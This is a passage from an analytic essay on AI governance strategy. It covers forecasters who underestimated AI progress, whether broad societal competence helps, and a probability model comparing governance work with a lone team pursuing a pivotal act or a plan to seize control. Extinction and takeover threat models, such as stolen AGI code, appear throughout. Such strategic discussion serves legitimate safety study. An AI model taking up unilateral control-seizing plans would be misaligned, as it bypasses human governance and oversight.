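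Karnofsky could fairly claim this as support, since he had recommended wealth. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because the countries most important to AI are already rich or have effective governments, and the United States had the highest preparedness score. Public trust also matters less for controlling advanced AI than it did in the pandemic. Governments then needed hundreds of millions of people to stay home and accept vaccines, so it mattered whether those people believed officials and each other. Controlling advanced AI requires a much smaller number of companies to obey. Officials who can write and enforce rules would help with that much more than Danish levels of trust among neighbors.

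### Good forecasters who underestimated AI

The people who are best at predicting elections and wars may not be as good at predicting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked about 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckoned that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

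Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

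This does not show that expertise beats forecasting skill in general. These questions all depend on the pace of one technology, so a single misjudgment about that pace produces many wrong answers. Experts also made some of the worst errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem during the year.

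Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median answer was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking ability. So the errors vary, and some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubted there was a special problem with AI.

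The most likely explanation for the errors is that good forecasters usually start from how often things have happened before and expect trends to continue or slow down. This works for elections and ceasefires. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often split the difference between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one was right. He had corrected this by the end of the year, and his forecasts improved. Keeping score helped him with AI, but only after months of being wrong, and a regulator might not have that long to correct its mistakes.

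For a government, the direction of a forecasting error matters as much as its size. Officials who expect AI to progress slowly will put off building the capacity to deal with it, and a respected panel of forecasters could give them a reason to delay.

### How long would it take?

In the 2014 conversation, Muehlhauser said that the habits GiveWell encouraged, such as thinking critically about what does good, would be "really useful 30 years from now", that is, in 2044. Kokotajlo now expects companies to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Either may be wrong, but if Kokotajlo is right, a program that takes a generation to work would come too late to help.

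Growth is slow by this standard, since an economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Nobody has a reliable way to raise trust within a country or make its politics less corrupt in a few years. Raising human intelligence would take even longer, at least 40 years according to *AI 2040*. Soares and Dai both favor it, but want the world to stop developing superintelligence first. That would allow enough time, but governments would have to maintain the ban for decades, which they could do only if they were already quite competent.

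Some general improvements produce results much sooner. GiveWell is an example. It began by comparing charities that worked on problems with good data, such as malaria, and nobody designed it to deal with AI. Its research on other causes became Open Philanthropy, which started funding AI safety in 2015, about a year after the conversation, and became one of the field's largest funders. Karnofsky had said he wanted to cover many possibilities in case his picture of the future was wrong. This approach worked for one small organization whose leaders were free to change their minds, but it would have been much harder for a ministry.

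### Competence for AI developers too

The more serious objection to broad programmes is that they also help the people building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser raised it in 2014 about economic growth. They thought many researchers could work in parallel on making AI more capable, whereas much safety research has to happen in sequence, so extra money and people would speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

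Suppose that building dangerous AI takes 3,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely, and that making it safe takes 20 years of work that must be done in sequence. With 100 researchers, the AI arrives in 30 years, ten years after the safety work is finished. If economic growth pays for 300 researchers, the AI arrives in ten years, ten years before the safety work is finished. Both men were far less sure of this argument than of their main views about AI, and Yudkowsky felt "non-virtuous" for thinking of calling growth bad.

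Steven Byrnes has a similar doubt about Dai's hope of making people smarter. AI researchers would be smarter too, and might produce superintelligence sooner if, as Byrnes believes, building it depends more on good ideas than on computing power. Dai and Soares hope that smarter people would also be more careful, but the people now racing to build superintelligence are smart and are racing anyway.

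Karnofsky compared growth to a huge wave that does much good, and said his opponents worried about it because it was also pushing one particular fish. He also argued that most people want to prevent disasters, so protective technology should usually get more effort than destructive technology. Faster progress then shortens the period in which somebody might get lucky and cause a disaster. If a dangerous stage carries a 1% risk each year, the total risk is about 39% if it lasts 50 years and 22% if it lasts 25.

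But that assumes moving faster leaves the yearly risk unchanged. If it doubles the risk to 2%, the total over 25 years is about 40%, and nothing is gained. Yudkowsky expected something like this. He said people hardly ever pay for prevention until there has been a large enough accident. If the technology moves slowly, the first accident will probably be fairly small and leave time to respond before the next. If it moves quickly, the first accident is worse and the next one follows sooner. The break-in at Hugging Face supports him on the order of events, since OpenAI slowed its work only afterwards. Karnofsky accepted that his argument fails when there is one specific danger and somebody has a specific plan for it.

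The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2014, because AI companies now attract so much money and talent that a slightly more prosperous or better-run society would speed them up only a little. It also applies more to some kinds of competence than to others. Faster economic growth helps both developers and regulators, while a better method for checking a company's safety claims mostly helps regulators. Forethought's proposal relies on this difference, which is only partial because companies can also use better forecasting and planning tools, and probably will before governments do.

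Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, gave a broader reply in a 2025 essay. He thinks the field has wrongly treated AI safety as a technical puzzle to be solved once, before a decisive moment. He sees it as a never-ending task for institutions, like keeping food or medicine safe. An owner could use even a perfectly aligned system recklessly, and new systems and uses will keep creating problems. Society will need auditors, laws and informed officials for as long as it has powerful AI.

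If Casper is right, improvements that arrive late are still worth having, because there will always be another problem they can help with. The race between capability and safety research would also matter less, since there would be no single deadline. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment must work on the first dangerous attempt, a competent regulator that appears a year too late is worthless. The value of general competence therefore depends largely on which of them is right about AI. Karnofsky suspected in 2014 that his differences with MIRI might stem from different expectations of how AI would arrive.

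### Which improvements are worth pursuing for AI

| Improvement | Can people bring it about? | Does it carry over to AI? | Soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster economic growth | Yes, gradually | Unclear, because it also pays for AI development | Probably not |
| Greater public trust | Nobody knows how to do it reliably | A little | Probably not |
| More intelligent people | Perhaps | Yes, for regulators and developers alike | Only during a long halt |
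| Governments that can hire experts and enforce rules | Yes, for one unit at a time | Yes | Possibly |
| Training and scoring people's judgment | Yes, with experimental evidence | Partly, since good general forecasters lagged behind AI | Yes |
| AI tools for forecasting and decisions | Yes, on short and clear questions | Not yet shown for policy questions | Yes, if officials use them |

The programmes in the last three rows are worth pursuing even for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, and they would work better together. A government could hire a small team to make public forecasts about AI every few months, and score them. AI tools could do much of the routine work, and AI researchers could argue with the results. The team would be wrong at first, as Todd was, but it would quickly learn of its mistakes.

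By then the program is hardly general any more. A team like that resembles the British AI Security Institute much more than it resembles Karnofsky's rising curve, and it would need the same protection from ordinary civil service rules. The pandemic data most strongly support broad reforms that would spread such competence through a whole government, such as better pay for specialists and faster hiring in every department, but these reforms are the least likely to finish in time. They cost little compared with what is at stake, and their other benefits would justify the expense, so a government has good reason to start on them. Someone with limited money whose only concern is AI should spend it on the team.

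## When doubt about institutions favours acting alone

Most of the people and groups in the table below thought institutions were coping badly with AI, yet they chose strategies as different as a secret project and a worldwide treaty.

| Who and when | Institutions | Alignment | Time left | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013 | Not handling the problem, and unlikely to start | Very hard, and safety has to come first | Probably decades | One careful team |
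| Yudkowsky, 2021–22 | A handful of governments could not stop the next builder | Needs something like a miracle | Two years or so after the first AGI | A pivotal act |
| Critch, 2022 | Weak, but might respond to alarming demonstrations | Needs great care | Enough for such demonstrations before AGI | A pivotal process |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Could not stop AI | Depends on who builds it | Hard to predict | A company at the front |
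| Anthropic, 2026 | Can slow AI but not ban it | Companies can probably manage it | Perhaps one or two years until AI builds its successor | A careful company that asks for rules |
| Christiano, 2013 | Would start to worry as AI came closer | Problems arrive roughly in order of difficulty | Perhaps years of warning | Let researchers and governments respond |
| British government, 2023 | Short of experts, but able to build one good unit | Left open | Short enough to hurry | A public testing body |
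| Karnofsky, 2014 | Improve as people grow richer | Too hard for one small team | Left open | General progress |
| MIRI, 2024 | Will very probably fail | Very unlikely in time | Median guess of nine years | An international halt |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Might make a deal, but not keep it for decades | Probably solvable in a decade, with AI's help | AI research automated by the end of 2028 | A ten-year treaty |

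MIRI's figure of nine years comes from a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, reported in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher said 52. Anthropic's figure comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning about AI's risks published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings.

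Altman in 2015, Yudkowsky in 2021 and MIRI in 2024 all expected governments to fail, but they chose a company, a pivotal act and a treaty respectively. Their beliefs about alignment better explain why they chose differently. OpenAI's founders thought a careful builder could make AI go well, so it was worth becoming one. Yudkowsky thought alignment needed a miracle, but he wanted a careful project in place to use the miracle if it came. By 2024 MIRI no longer expected one in time, so the remaining option was to stop AI development. Beliefs about time explain less, since Amodei and Kokotajlo both think AI may soon do its own research, but Amodei runs a company and Kokotajlo proposes a treaty.

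The same doubt leads the policy analyst Dean Ball to prefer light regulation. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but considers the American government incompetent and self-serving. The essay attributes the disagreement mainly to his low estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

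MIRI's strategy may also have come before its doubt about institutions. According to the 2024 update, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and turned to alignment around 2003. MIRI therefore planned to build the AI itself before it worried about alignment, so its low opinion of institutions can explain only why it kept the plan.

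### A simple model

Let *G* be the chance that governance succeeds, meaning that laws or treaties get the world safely through the acute risk period. Let *U* be the chance that a single team manages it if governance fails. The overall chance of success is

*G* + (1 − *G*)*U*.

Suppose someone has a fixed amount of resources, such as one organization's annual budget. Spending it on governance raises *G* by *g* and the overall chance of success by *g*(1 − *U*). This is slightly less than *g* because the team would have saved some of the worlds that the extra governance work saves.

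Spending it on the team adds *u* to *U*, which is worth *u*(1 − *G*) because the team matters only if governance fails. But a unilateral plan may also lower *G* by some amount *d*, for instance by frightening rivals or by drawing talented people away from policy. That costs *d*(1 − *U*). If we ignore the tiny product of *u* and *d*, the team is the better use of the effort only if

*u*(1 − *G*) > (*g* + *d*)(1 − *U*).

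Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 10% and *U* is 2%, so the overall chance is 11.8%. If the effort goes to governance, it adds 0.5 percentage points to *G*. If it goes to the team, it adds 0.2 points to *U*, but the team's plan lowers *G* by 0.1 points. Governance work then raises the overall chance by 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49 points. The team's work raises it by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.08 points.

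Greater doubt about governments hardly changes this. If *G* falls from 20% to 5%, 1 − *G* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so the term *u*(1 − *G*) rises by only about 19%. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the gains in percentage points.

| Assumption changed | Governance work | The team's work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| *G* is 5%, not 10% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| *U* is 50%, not 2% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
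| *u* is 1 point, not 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| *g* is 0.05 points, not 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| *d* is 0.3 points, not 0.1 | 0.49 | −0.11 |

The team's own work is the better choice if it is much more productive, with *u* above about 0.65 points, or if governance work achieves less than about a sixth of what the example assumes. Optimism about alignment also strengthens the case for the team's work far more than pessimism about governments does. Raising *U* to 50% nearly halves the threshold that the team's work has to meet. This fits the first table, where the people who founded companies were those who thought careful builders could succeed.

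If *d* is above about 0.18 points, the team's work does net harm. But *d* can also be negative. For example, a researcher who publishes a good method for detecting deception in AI systems helps any regulator who wants to use it, which raises *G* as well as *U*. The model therefore counts against secret projects and plans to seize control much more than against alignment research.

*U* can also stand for the chance that things go well without governance, whoever is responsible. Ball's position makes sense on this reading. If *U* is 90%, the same governance work adds only 0.05 points. If clumsy regulation also lowers *U* by 0.1 points, the loss is 0.09, and leaving AI mostly alone is better. Someone who puts *U* at 2% has much less to fear from bad regulation, because it can lower *U* by at most 0.02 points.

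### Does a low chance mean that effort is wasted?

A pessimist can reply that *g* tends to be low when *G* is low, since a government with almost no chance of acting is probably also very hard to influence. Yudkowsky often counts progress in log odds, which can make this argument precise. If each unit of effort adds the same small amount *k* to the log odds of success, it adds about *kG*(1 − *G*) to *G*. Effort that adds 0.5 percentage points when *G* is 10% would add only about 0.055 points when *G* is 1%.

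Suppose the same effort would also add *k* to the team's log odds, so that *u* is *kU*(1 − *U*). Setting *d* aside, the team is then the better use of effort exactly when *U* is greater than *G*. A person who gives governments a 1% chance and the team 2% should back the team, while a person who gives governments 10% and the team 2% should back governance. This is the best case for letting doubt about institutions decide the matter, but even here that doubt counts only in comparison with doubt about the team. If the team harms governance, *U* must be higher still.

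How hard governments are to move is partly an empirical question. Soares's complaint that lobbying over dangerous virus research had got nowhere was evidence about *g*, so it is more relevant than a general remark that governments are incompetent. Greenblatt's ladder of plans instead starts from how much political will there is. *The current bottleneck is political will* objects that this treats will as fixed when people can raise it.

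The essay offers some evidence that modest efforts to influence governments achieve a lot. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The field of AI governance had about 500 people, and in the United States researchers outnumbered advocates by about 3.6 to 1. Samuel Buteau of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone on the Canadian Parliament, got members from several parties to sign a statement, and hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. CeSIA believes it was the first organization to brief three major international institutions on loss of control, and early efforts usually achieve more than later ones.

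These are reasons to think *g* is not tiny, but they come from someone who runs an advocacy organization, as the essay says at the start. Talking also takes little commitment. Of the 40 members of Congress, the essay counts only about three who had gone much further, and it cites a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to require tests for loss of control. It also cites research on doorstep persuasion, where a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates should expect almost nothing from a single meeting with an official.

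Even if governments are willing, *g* is close to zero if superintelligence arrives in two years and a treaty takes five. But short timelines also make it harder for a small team to catch up with companies spending billions of dollars.

### The team lives in the same society

The model so far lets someone lower *G* without changing *U*, but in practice many of the reasons for doubting governments also apply to the team. It hires from the same universities, and it needs protection from spies, which only a competent state is good at providing.

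In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, for example, Yudkowsky imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing a copy of a careful project's code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies, and everybody dies. The project's only mistake in this story is failing to keep its code secret in a world with careless governments.

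Suppose greater doubt about society halves every quantity in the starting example, so that *G* is 5%, *U* is 1%, and *g*, *u* and *d* are half as large. Governance work now adds about 0.25 points and the team's work about 0.05. The ratio between them was about six to one and is now about five and a half to one. Both plans look worse, but the choice between them has barely changed.

Doubt about institutions therefore favors acting alone only if it concerns a failing that impairs governments but not the team. For example, a legislature can deadlock, and a treaty can fail because one country refuses to sign, whereas a company's founders need only agree among themselves. A weak government might also interfere less with the team. In 2021 Yudkowsky feared that public alarm would lead to a government AGI project, which he thought would be "much more hopeless" than DeepMind. But the failing he stressed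 most, incompetence at judging whether alignment work is real, affects the team too. The unilateralist's curse weakens the case for acting alone further, because a team that goes ahead has probably overestimated its own *U*.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes another way to compare plans, by asking which paths to success depend on the fewest conditions. On its reading of one study, building an "off switch" and then halting AI development depends on the fewest, and can succeed in more than one way. This contradicts the common intuition that acting alone is simpler. Counting conditions is crude, since one may be much harder to meet than five others together, but it helps reveal those that supporters of a team acting alone tend to leave out, such as security against states.

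### Pessimism that brings about what it predicts

The model also treats *G* as independent of people's estimates of it. But people decide whether to work on governance by estimating *G*, and *G* depends partly on how many of them do.

Suppose governance has a 2% chance if few people work on it and a 20% chance if many do, and that people join only if they think the chance is at least 10%. A forecast of either 2% or 20% will be accurate if everyone believes it, because nobody joins in the first case and everyone joins in the second. Nobody gains by changing course alone, so a pessimistic community can stay stuck at 2%, the kind of trap *Inadequate Equilibria* describes. Its members will see governments do nothing and take this as proof that their pessimism was right.

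Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem in his preface to the 2021 chat and credited Critch with the reminder. In the chat, he suggested that national security officials might explain to their foreign counterparts why stealing and running AGI code was as bad as launching nuclear weapons. But he asked participants to talk with him "a lot more" before trying anything like this, because it might backfire and he wasn't sure anyone should invite more attention from those officials.

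Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay got a more reasonable response than MIRI had expected. MIRI's pessimism may still have been right in 2021, since ChatGPT came out in between and made officials much more willing to listen. But people who hold back for fear of a bad response can't find out whether they would have got one.

Wei Dai thinks MIRI's early plan had a downside of this sort. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he recalls urging MIRI in 2004 to put more resources into publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and to study ways of making people smarter. He suspects the second idea faded partly because Yudkowsky was optimistic about building a safe AI directly, though he has no direct evidence. Another participant remembers telling people more recently that this work needed talent and funding, and being told, wrongly, that MIRI was surely doing it already. These are recollections,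 and the participant also blamed the idea's unpopularity, but they suggest that one prominent plan can crowd out others without anyone arguing against them.

Staying silent about AI risks can do the same damage as pessimism about institutions. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports on 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or the disempowerment of humanity. About ten organizations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, sent a joint submission that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would otherwise dismiss it. CeSIA refused to sign, though it had removed a page about risks from its own website to look more respectable. Officials will not act on a danger they never hear about, and their inaction then seems to justify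 keeping quiet.

Telling the public that nobody knows how to align superintelligence seems to have raised political will in 2023, but telling other advocates that governments will never act gives them a reason not to try. The essay also reports Richard Ngo's warning that raising awareness without concrete proposals can push people into racing or founding new labs, and it names OpenAI as an example.

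Estimates of *g* are also easier to correct than estimates of *U*. Anyone who doubts that governments will listen can send one person to a parliament, as ControlAI did in Canada, and revise *g* within a year. A team can test its staff, its security and its methods on weaker systems, but it cannot fully test *U* without running the dangerous system.
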